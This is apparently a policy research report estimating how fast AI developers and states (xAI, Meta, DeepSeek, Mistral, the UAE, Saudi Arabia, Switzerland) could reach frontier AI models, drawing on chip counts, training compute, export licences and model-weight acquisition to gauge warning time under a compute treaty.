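Elon Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023. McBride (2023) reported that its staff came from places including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Tesla and the University of Toronto. Toby Pohlen had spent more than six years at DeepMind and Greg Yang five at Microsoft, according to a staff list in Fortune (2023), and Kyle Kosic had worked at OpenAI. Musk had registered the company that March, so some work may have begun before the announcement.

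The team trained a prototype with 33 billion weights, then a larger model, Grok-1, which finished pretraining in October. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), published on 3 November, called it "the best we could do with 2 months of training". Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but not GPT-4. It scored 63.2% on a set of programming tasks, close to GPT-4's 67%, but only 23.9% on a set of maths problems where GPT-4 scored 42.5%.

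xAI rented chips from Oracle until at least 2024. Its own cluster, Colossus, started up with 100,000 H100s over the first weekend of September 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, 122 days after work began. Pretraining of Grok 3 finished in early January 2025, according to Junge, in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, and xAI released a test version on 19 February.

Those dates allow a rough check of the chip arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6×10^26 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s 154 days at 35% utilisation. Pretraining actually took at most about 125 days, while xAI was still adding chips. R&D World repeats a figure of 200 million GPU-hours from Wikipedia, which would mean only 83 days on 100,000 chips and about half the compute that Epoch AI estimates. On either figure, the chip-only breakout time was a fair guide to how long xAI would take once Colossus was running, but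 it would have been a poor guide in July 2023, when xAI had no software or recipe of its own.

Grok 3 was briefly among the best models in the world. An early version ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) also reports that Grok 3 scored 75.4% on GPQA, the advanced science test, with its extra reasoning switched off, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.0%. Grok 3's most impressive result, 93.3% on a new maths competition, is harder to compare with other models' scores because the model made 64 attempts at each problem and submitted its most common answer.

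xAI then lost ground. By late March 2026 all 11 of Musk's cofounders had left, according to The Next Web (2026). Musk wrote that the company "was not built right first time around", in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and that it was rebuilding from the foundations up. In July Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, still described Grok as behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in both ability and revenue.

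The rebuilding seems to have worked quickly. In August, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an index that combines nine benchmarks, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The next version, Grok 4.7, came out in September with a new base model. It beat Fable 5.1 on legal and chip-design tasks but fell behind GPT-6 Astra on chip design, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026).

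xAI had fewer chips than its main competitors, so the departures may not be the only cause of its weak period. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a third of OpenAI's total. The company was back near the front within five months of the founders' last reported departures. By then it had a working cluster, its own software and some outside help. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first model the company trained with Cursor, which makes coding tools. SpaceX has since bought Cursor.

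### Meta before and after Llama 4

Meta most closely matches a builder that already has its chips and decides to make a frontier model. Its 2024 model, Llama 3.1, took an estimated 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, more than GPT-4. Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and disappointed many users. Some people accused Meta of training it on public test questions, which a former Meta executive denied in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

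A shortage of chips did not hold Meta back. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of the training compute for Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, is 5.2×10^25 FLOP, about a ninth of Grok 3's. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform that much computation in 17 days. Meta owned around 2.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though it used many of them to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

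In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. Meta had just bought a 49% stake in Wang's data company, Scale AI, for $14.3 billion. It also hired researchers from its competitors on very high pay. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (Arab News, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta said it had "rebuilt our AI stack from the ground up" over nine months.

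Meta said its new methods could match the older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute (Fortune, 2026). If so, nine months of work on methods helped Meta as much as a cluster ten times larger would have. But Maverick was an easy model to improve on, and the comparison is Meta's own. Muse Spark led on some tests of medical knowledge and images but fell short in programming and agentic tasks, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta presented it as one step on a "scaling ladder", in which each model tests the methods before the company trains a larger one.

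Meta released its next family of models on 12 October 2026, 16 months after the reorganisation. In Meta's view, they could compete at the frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*), and one headline described them as having reached it (Forlini, 2026, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*). Meta already had huge clusters, experienced engineers, plenty of data and a model that had once been near the frontier, so most newcomers will probably take longer.

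### DeepSeek and Mistral

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 A100 chips by the end of 2022, mainly for its trading research. In July 2023 it set up DeepSeek, which it staffed largely with recent graduates of Chinese universities. DeepSeek released its first models that November, its V3 base model in December 2024, and its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1.

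DeepSeek spent very little of those 18 months on V3's final training run. According to R&D World, the run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia sold in China. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could in principle have finished it in 28 hours. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 would have taken 13 days. DeepSeek spent most of its time developing methods, and its engineers had learned to run a large cluster before the company existed.

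Mistral started with fewer chips but more experienced people. One of the French company's three founders came from DeepMind and the other two from Meta, where they had worked on the first Llama model. They founded Mistral in April 2023 and released a small model in September. Mistral Large followed in February 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.1×10^25 FLOP, about half as much as GPT-4. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, matched GPT-4's training compute 15 months after the company began.

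Mistral matched GPT-4's compute in July 2024, but this put it only arguably near the frontier because OpenAI had released GPT-4 16 months earlier. Mistral has since fallen well behind. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (October 2026) wrote that more than 20 Chinese downloadable models would be ahead of the best Western ones without the new models from Meta and Reflection. He called the newly announced Mistral Large 4 strong, but Mistral had not yet released its weights.

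Mistral and xAI both reached a fixed level of compute or ability much sooner than a lasting place at the frontier. The time to reach a fixed level is what matters for a treaty threshold. Mistral passed 10^25 FLOP in about ten months, though xAI took 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### Chips outside the leading laboratories

Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies that are not using them to build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

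Epoch AI's later estimates for the five best-resourced developers add up to 6.1 million:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 4% |
| Everyone else | 9.9 million | 62% |

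If only 12 million were running, the five developers' share would be just over half. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders don't know how each company divides its chips between AI research and its other businesses.

The remaining chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, downloadable models, and AI for video, biology and robotics. There are enough of them to form 99 clusters of 100,000, but they are spread over many sites, and their owners would have to stop other work to use them for a training run.

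A company can lead in AI without owning its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana campus alone held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic. Amazon has its own Nova models, but it also profits when Anthropic succeeds.

Microsoft is the best example of a company that had plenty of chips but started late. In March 2024 it hired most of the staff of Inflection, which had trained a model with 10^25 FLOP the year before. The new team, Microsoft AI, released its first large model for testing in August 2025, 17 months later. Pretraining its next base model, MAI-Base-1, took roughly 6×10^24 FLOP, assuming Microsoft measured utilisation against its chips' 16-bit speed. That estimate is less than Inflection used in 2023 and under 1% of GPT-6 Astra's compute.

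Microsoft's slow start is weak evidence of how long it takes to develop a frontier model, because the company had good reasons to wait. It could already sell OpenAI's models, and until October 2025 its contract with OpenAI restricted its own pursuit of artificial general intelligence. Epoch AI says it knows little about how much computing power Microsoft and Amazon now devote to their own models.

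### Why SpaceX rents chips to its rivals

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, has some of the largest clusters in the world and rents much of their capacity to competitors. Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). The deal covers about 325,000 GPUs, including all of Colossus 1, which by Epoch AI's figures held about half of xAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 GPUs. Reflection pays $150 million a month for chips in Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

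SpaceX may have had more chips than its researchers could use well. The first of these deals came in May 2026, two months after Musk said xAI was being rebuilt. Wccftech adds a technical reason, the messy mixture of GPU types in Colossus 1. In a synchronous training run every chip waits for the slowest one, so a mixed cluster is more useful for serving customers than for training a single large model.

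The commercial explanation is at least as strong. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but in early 2026 its revenue and usage were growing at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It needed chips immediately, and a new data centre can take years to build. The contract works out at about $5.30 per GPU-hour, well above the $2 often charged for an H100, though some of the chips are newer.

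SpaceX was also preparing to go public in June 2026, and the deal gave investors evidence that its AI business could make money. The AI division had lost about $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue reached $7.56 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). At the contract price, Anthropic's payments would account for about half of that.

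Meta's behaviour also suggests that a company can rent out chips without giving up on frontier models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in July 2026 Meta was discussing leasing computing capacity to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years. Three months later, Meta released its most competitive models. SpaceX likewise kept enough of Colossus 2 to train Grok 5, according to its filing.

The exit clause is the most important part of these contracts for estimating warning time. SpaceX can end the Anthropic and Google deals with 90 days' notice and recover about 435,000 GPUs. A government breaking an agreement might not wait that long. Estimates of what a company could train should therefore include the chips it has rented out, and add up to three months for getting them back.

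### How far the cases apply to other builders

Nearly all these companies recruited people who had already trained large models elsewhere. xAI's 19 months and Mistral's 15 therefore don't include the years their founders spent learning at DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The main exception, DeepSeek, was already running one of China's larger clusters.

The frontier has also moved, and matching GPT-6 Astra takes about 48 times as much compute as matching GPT-4 did. Today's newcomers have better free software, published training recipes and AI agents, which partly offset this. Reflection had all of these and strong funding, including $800 million from Nvidia, but its first model was still well behind the best.

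Test scores probably make the intervals look shorter than they were. Companies choose which results to publish, and followers can match the leaders' scores more easily on some tests than on others, as Grok-1's results show. To avoid testing Grok-1 on questions it had seen in training, xAI used a Hungarian school maths exam published after it had collected its training data, and marked the answers by hand. Grok-1 got 59% and GPT-4 got 68%. Few companies run such a check, and a model that does well on an exam may still be unable to complete a long programming job.

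Companies that failed are harder to find. Epoch AI searched for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and found 33, the newest from about mid-2025. It reviewed releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware, including Microsoft, but found smaller developers' models mainly through their test scores. It could have missed a little-known company that used that much computing to train a poor model, especially if the company never released it. Inflection left a public record because it published its results before Microsoft hired its staff.

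With these biases in mind, the cases support three rough intervals:

| Starting point | Time to a model near the frontier | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced team with its own software and recipe receives a large cluster | 5 to 6 months | xAI, September 2024 |
| Well-funded company assembles a strong team and has or can rent chips | 15 to 19 months | Mistral, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI |
| Company has money and chips but a slower start or less focus | More than 2 years, possibly never | Microsoft, Reflection |

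The only precedent for a state that cannot recruit from a leading laboratory is DeepSeek, which took 18 months. The state would also have to add the time DeepSeek's parent company spent learning to run a cluster.

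## States with many chips and few frontier models: the Gulf purchasers

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are the clearest examples of states that set out to buy chips before they had people who could train a frontier model. Both are rich and have announced data centres as large as any in the world. By December 2026 they had received only a small share of the chips they wanted, much of that capacity was for American companies, and neither country was known to have trained a model near the frontier.

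### Orders, licences and deliveries

Announcements usually give a data centre's size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of power. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, plans to add about 27,000 chips that will need up to 84 MW, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that rate, a gigawatt would run about 320,000 chips.

The largest Gulf project is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The American and Emirati presidents attended its unveiling in May 2025, when work began on a first data centre of 1 GW (U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025)). The two governments agreed that the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A fifth of these would go directly to G42, the Abu Dhabi company leading the project, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export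 rules for UAE*. Nvidia's GB300 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so a full year's quota of GB300s would equal about 1.1 million H100s.

Deliveries have been much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the first licences under the agreement covered only data centres run by American companies and left out G42. In November 2025 the US government let G42 and Humain each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, or about 80,000 H100s (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The first shipment reached the UAE six months later, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

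In July 2026 the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington still expected the campus to have 500 MW online by the end of the year (Almheiri 2026, *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*). By December, builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW, and the company was starting to commission them (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Those 200 MW are 4% of the announced 5 GW, and testing a new cluster of this size can take months.

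The rest of the campus may differ considerably from the original plan. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that planners now want a network of smaller sites, some underground. Training one model on all the chips would then require fast links between the sites.

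Saudi Arabia is further behind. In September 2026 Humain and DataVolt began building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). That month Humain also chose an infrastructure contractor for a 6 GW campus (MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026)). In October it was still inviting bids to build a 100 MW site in Riyadh (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)).

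Humain's borrowing is a better guide to what it can install soon. In November it signed two loan agreements with a state infrastructure fund. One provides up to $293 million for chips that will use about 25 MW, and the other up to $373 million for grid connections that could eventually supply 1 GW (Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026)). At Humain's own ratio of chips to power, 25 MW would run about 8,000 chips.

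| Project | Announced | Licensed | In place by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 to April 2027 | First chips delivered in May; buildings for 200 MW finished in December |
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion of investment | Licences from the Biden administration | More than 21,000 GPUs by November 2025 |
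| Aleria, Abu Dhabi | Chip deal with Nvidia in March 2026 | Terms not public | 16,000 chips, according to an August report |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Campuses of 6 GW and 1.5 GW | 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | Installation of up to 84 MW planned to start in the last quarter |

### Owning, hosting and using

A state hosts chips that are on its territory, owns chips that it or a company it controls has bought, and can use chips when its own engineers decide what to run on them. States often meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. In 2023 Emirati researchers trained a large model on chips they rented from Amazon. Today the UAE hosts many chips that Emirati researchers cannot use.

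Microsoft, for example, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that it used its GPUs in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. Emirati customers can send questions to those models, but this access does not let them start a training run on Microsoft's machines.

The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. G42 is building it for OpenAI (G42, 2025), and its operators are OpenAI and Oracle, according to EnterpriseAM. G42's chief executive said in January 2026 that the company's first chip deliveries would go into the cluster's first 200 MW, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. So even the chips licensed to an Emirati company seem to be mainly for an American tenant.

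Humain has made similar choices. Fifty of its planned 84 MW are for an American customer it has not named (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). The remaining 34 MW would run about 11,000 chips. Nebius, an Amsterdam cloud company, is the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, on the Red Sea (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)).

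Some chips are under more local control. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes the largest known example. The National (2026) presents the Emirati company's deal with Nvidia as part of an effort to keep important data and AI systems under national control. If all 16,000 chips are GB300s, they are equivalent to about 36,000 H100s and could perform 10^26 FLOP in 92 days at 35% utilisation. A purely Emirati project may have fewer chips, because Aleria's expansion also includes a data centre in the United States.

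G42 also has a cloud company, Core42, which operates GPUs in the UAE, America and Africa (SemiAnalysis). Core42's staff therefore know how to run clusters, though they run many of them for other people.

### What the licences require

The November 2025 approvals required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The US government did not specify them, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged it to publish them.

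More is known about the Emirati side. G42 keeps its American chips in what the two governments call a Regulated Technology Environment. The UAE's ambassador in Washington listed its safeguards as regular audits, third-party checks and active oversight by both governments (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports that the environment follows American cybersecurity standards. In March 2026 the State Department tied further chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

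G42 has since added a monitoring system, which Almheiri says lets American partners monitor the chips continuously. A US official told Congress that it was meant to confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of American export rules. The US government has worried mainly about Chinese customers. An Emirati institute that trained a very large model would probably be a permitted user, so American officials might see the training run but have no rule to stop it.

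The ambassador has called the arrangement a new "Gold Standard". The phrase recalls the nuclear agreement of 2009, in which the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel in return for American help with power reactors. The AI arrangement is weaker in one respect, because the nuclear promise kept centrifuges out of the country, whereas the UAE already has the chips and the safeguards have to control how people use them.

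In July 2026 the United States relaxed its chip export rules for the UAE (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, can now import advanced AI chips without a licence. So can G42, Core42 and eight American companies. State-owned corporations and government contractors are not covered unless the rule lists them. The rule does not name the two Emirati institutes that have trained the country's best-known models, so their need for a licence depends on whether they count as government agencies.

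Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. Freifeld also quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who objected that sensitive technology might reach China and that an Emirati royal linked to G42 had bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply again. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42's executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. A sale would secure the supply of chips but leave the UAE hosting more chips that it does not own. If the exemption lapsed, G42 would have trouble buying new chips, but the chips it had already installed would keep working.

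The exemption for government agencies has no end date, so it is the simplest way for the UAE to acquire chips that it owns, hosts and can use. A ministry would need about 44,000 GB300s to match 100,000 H100s. The rule does not require ministries to join G42's monitoring system, but separate American restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply.

### Taking over a foreign company's chips

A government has some power over machines on its soil even if a foreign company runs them. It can cut the electricity or refuse permits for the next building, and it could use this leverage to demand a share of the computing time. But the company would still run the machines, so it would see any job using tens of thousands of chips and could tell Washington.

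The government could also seize the data centre. Soldiers could take the building in a day, but the operator could revoke passwords and delete its software remotely, and its engineers might leave. Local staff would then have to reinstall everything and learn how the cluster behaves. Free software would help, and in Abu Dhabi the people who built the power and cooling systems already work for a G42 company. The seizure would be obvious, and the new operators could expect no more chips or spare parts from America.

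If the first 200 MW of capacity in Abu Dhabi holds G42's 35,000 GB300s, a competent team that seized it could perform 10^26 FLOP in 42 days at 35% utilisation. A less experienced team, at 20% utilisation, would need 74 days. Matching GPT-6 Astra's compute would take 420 days at 35%, long enough for frontier developers to move well ahead. Seizing the chips could therefore get a state past a fixed treaty threshold, but it would be a poor way to catch up with OpenAI.

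### What Gulf developers have trained

The UAE's best-known models come from two institutions. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models, which are unrelated to the Kimi K2 models of the Chinese company Moonshot. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority created ALLaM, an Arabic and English model family that Humain now develops.

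The table lists models that these developers trained from scratch. The compute figures use the formula 6 × weights × tokens, and the last column assumes 35% utilisation.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (TII, 2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8×10^24 | 30 hours |
| Falcon-H1-34B (TII, 2025) | 34 billion | Up to 18 trillion | Up to 3.7×10^24 | 29 hours |
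| K2-V2 (MBZUAI, 2025) | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0×10^24 | 40 hours |
| ALLaM-7B (Saudi Arabia, 2024) | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | 2.2×10^23 | Under 2 hours |

Falcon-180B was a serious attempt to compete. It came out six months after GPT-4, used nearly a fifth as much compute and was for a time the largest model that anyone could download. Its test scores generally fell between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. K2-V2 used more compute than Falcon-180B, but the frontier had moved much further by then, and K2-V2 used only about 1% as much compute as Grok 4. In MBZUAI's own tests, K2-V2 scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which was then more than a year old, and a little lower than the larger Qwen3-235B, which had come out about seven months before K2-V2.

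Other Gulf models were built on models from other developers. K2 Think, a reasoning model that MBZUAI released in September 2025, was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with further training. MBZUAI said it matched much larger models in maths, but researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some of the test problems had appeared in its training data. A few months later MBZUAI released a second version based on K2-V2 instead of Alibaba's model. The early ALLaM family also included models of up to 70 billion weights built on Meta's Llama 2.

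Building on another laboratory's model is a sensible way to get a good Arabic model cheaply, but it gives a team little practice at pretraining. So the models trained from scratch are better evidence of what the Gulf can do alone. Judging by those models, TII and MBZUAI can pretrain a respectable model with about 5×10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be 20 times larger, and a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would be about 200 times larger.

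### What the Gulf has, rents and lacks

| Component | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Has tens of thousands of chips; foreign companies operate many of them | Building; has a licence for 35,000 GB300s |
| Training software | Has it for thousands of chips | Can download it; less experience of large runs |
| Pretraining data | Has it | Has Arabic data; can download the rest |
| Post-training tasks and environments | Would have to buy most of them | Would have to buy most of them |
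| Training recipe | Has one for about 5×10^24 FLOP | Has one for small models |
| Experienced staff | Has a core team; lacks people who have worked on frontier-sized runs | Lacks them |

The UAE's software is better than its models' rankings suggest. TII wrote its own training framework for Falcon-180B and ran it on up to 4,096 A100s. TII reported using about seven million GPU-hours, which implies a utilisation of nearly 50%, higher than many larger developers have achieved. Emirati developers have also trained models, including the Arabic model Jais 2, on Cerebras machines. But nobody in the Gulf is known to have kept a single training job running on 100,000 chips.

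A shortage of pretraining data is unlikely to hold either country back. TII filtered about five trillion tokens of web text for its first Falcon models and published part of the collection, and MBZUAI has since released larger datasets. Reinforcement learning environments are a bigger gap, but both countries can afford them. At the usual market prices, 100,000 tasks would cost less than Humain borrowed in its two November loans.

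The UAE's recipe is well documented because MBZUAI publishes its data, code and training logs. A team that wanted to train a much larger model could start from K2-V2's records, though it would still have to run the intermediate tests.

Staff are the most serious shortage. The UAE depends heavily on foreign researchers, who can leave. Several engineers behind the first Falcon models left in 2023 and founded Adaptive ML, a start-up in Paris. MBZUAI has opened laboratories in Paris and Silicon Valley, which helps it recruit people who don't want to move to Abu Dhabi. If the UAE ever broke an agreement, the staff in those laboratories would be outside the country and subject to other governments' laws.

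### Latent capability or dependence

On one reading, the Gulf states are acquiring a latent ability to build frontier models, much as a large civilian nuclear industry gives a country a latent ability to build weapons. Chips last for years, so a government can buy them first and hire people later. Forty experienced engineers would cost far less than the chips, and TII and MBZUAI could supply much of the rest of the team. On this view, other governments should assume that the UAE could start developing frontier models about as fast as it could recruit.

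The opposite reading is that the Gulf states host machines they don't fully control. American companies run many of them, American officials can monitor G42's, and Washington can cut off the supply of new ones. The Middle East Institute treats Gulf data centres as a way to expand America's computing capacity. If the UAE seized OpenAI's cluster, it would also put its other American business at risk, including the investments in Anthropic and xAI that Almheiri mentions.

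The landlord reading is currently more convincing for frontier models. Too few chips are under Emirati control, and hiring doesn't solve this. Matching GPT-6 Astra's compute on Aleria's 16,000 chips would take about two and a half years. Even companies that assembled experienced teams needed 15 to 19 months to approach the frontier, and recruiting is probably harder in the UAE because Iran recently attacked it.

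The case that these states have latent capability is stronger if the threshold is fixed at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Aleria's chips might be enough to train a model above that threshold in about three months, and the UAE already has people who have trained models using a twentieth of that compute. Saudi Arabia would take longer because it has fewer experienced people and had barely begun installing its chips.

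The balance could change quickly. If G42 received its full share of 100,000 GB300s in a year and kept them for itself, it would have about 228,000 H100-equivalents, enough to match GPT-6 Astra's compute in 147 days. Outsiders could watch for this change by counting the chips whose use an Emirati team controls. Other possible signs are a large order from a ministry, the departure of a foreign tenant, or a group of pretraining engineers moving to Abu Dhabi.

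### Switzerland, with the opposite shortage

Switzerland has plenty of researchers and few chips. Its two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, are among the strongest in Europe, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich. The institutes and the national supercomputing centre released an open model, Apertus, in September 2025. It has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 6.3×10^24 FLOP, slightly more than K2-V2 took.

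The Swiss team trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with about 10,750 chips of roughly the H100's speed. Even if Alps did nothing else, it would need 311 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and eight and a half years to match GPT-6 Astra's compute. In peacetime, Switzerland could instead match Astra's compute by renting 100,000 H100s for 334 days, which would cost about $1.6 billion. If Switzerland were breaking an international agreement, cloud companies would probably refuse to rent it the chips.

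Switzerland also hosts engineers much as the UAE hosts chips. Many of the best in Zurich work for American companies and could not legally bring their employers' methods to a government project. The Swiss government could seize a building full of servers, but it would have to persuade the engineers to change jobs.

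## Acquiring a trained model instead of training one

Switzerland's Alps supercomputer would need eight and a half years to match GPT-6 Astra's training compute, but it could run several hundred copies of a finished model within days of receiving the weights. The weights are the product of the data work, the experiments and the training run, so whoever obtains them skips nearly all of the time needed to develop a model. A state or company can buy the weights, receive them as a gift, steal them, or download them if the developer has published them.

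The American research organisation RAND (2024) made the same point in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that drew on interviews with 32 experts. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and the computing power to run the model. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information and many employees have to know it. A thief might also be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

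### How big the file is

The size of the file depends on the number of weights and the precision of each:

file size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often round the finished weights from 16 bits to eight or four, which makes the file smaller and the model slightly worse. Amazon Ergo is the leading American model that anyone can download, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It has about 1.1 trillion weights, so at eight bits each the file is about 1.1 terabytes. Tunguz reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights.

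| Model | Bits per weight | File size | Download time at 10 gigabits per second | H100s needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | 16 | 2.2 TB | 29 minutes | 28 |
| Amazon Ergo | 8 | 1.1 TB | 15 minutes | 14 |
| Amazon Ergo | 4 | 0.55 TB | 7 minutes | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 5.6 TB | 75 minutes | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1.4 TB | 19 minutes | 18 |

A running model also needs memory for the conversations in progress, so the 8-bit version of Ergo would need 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers. An inspector looking for clusters of 100,000 chips would not notice them. Ergo uses about 55 billion weights per token, and each takes roughly two operations. At 10% utilisation, 16 H100s could generate about 14,000 tokens a second, enough for nearly 300 users or agents at 50 tokens a second each.

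### Downloading a published model

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. Most developers publish only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

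Downloading an open-weight model is legal, free and fast. The Emirati and Saudi developers who built models on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama started this way. The original developer cannot recall the copies or enforce safeguards on them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly do not cover open ones so far.

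The main drawback is that the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. Raschka measured the gap by finding, for each open model, when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and Ergo was 175 days behind when it was released in December. Most of the other major open releases that Raschka lists were also two to six months behind at launch.

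Other general measures give similar figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The gap in cyber skills seems to be wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index and matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had found its predecessor, GLM-5.2, to be four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American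 models.

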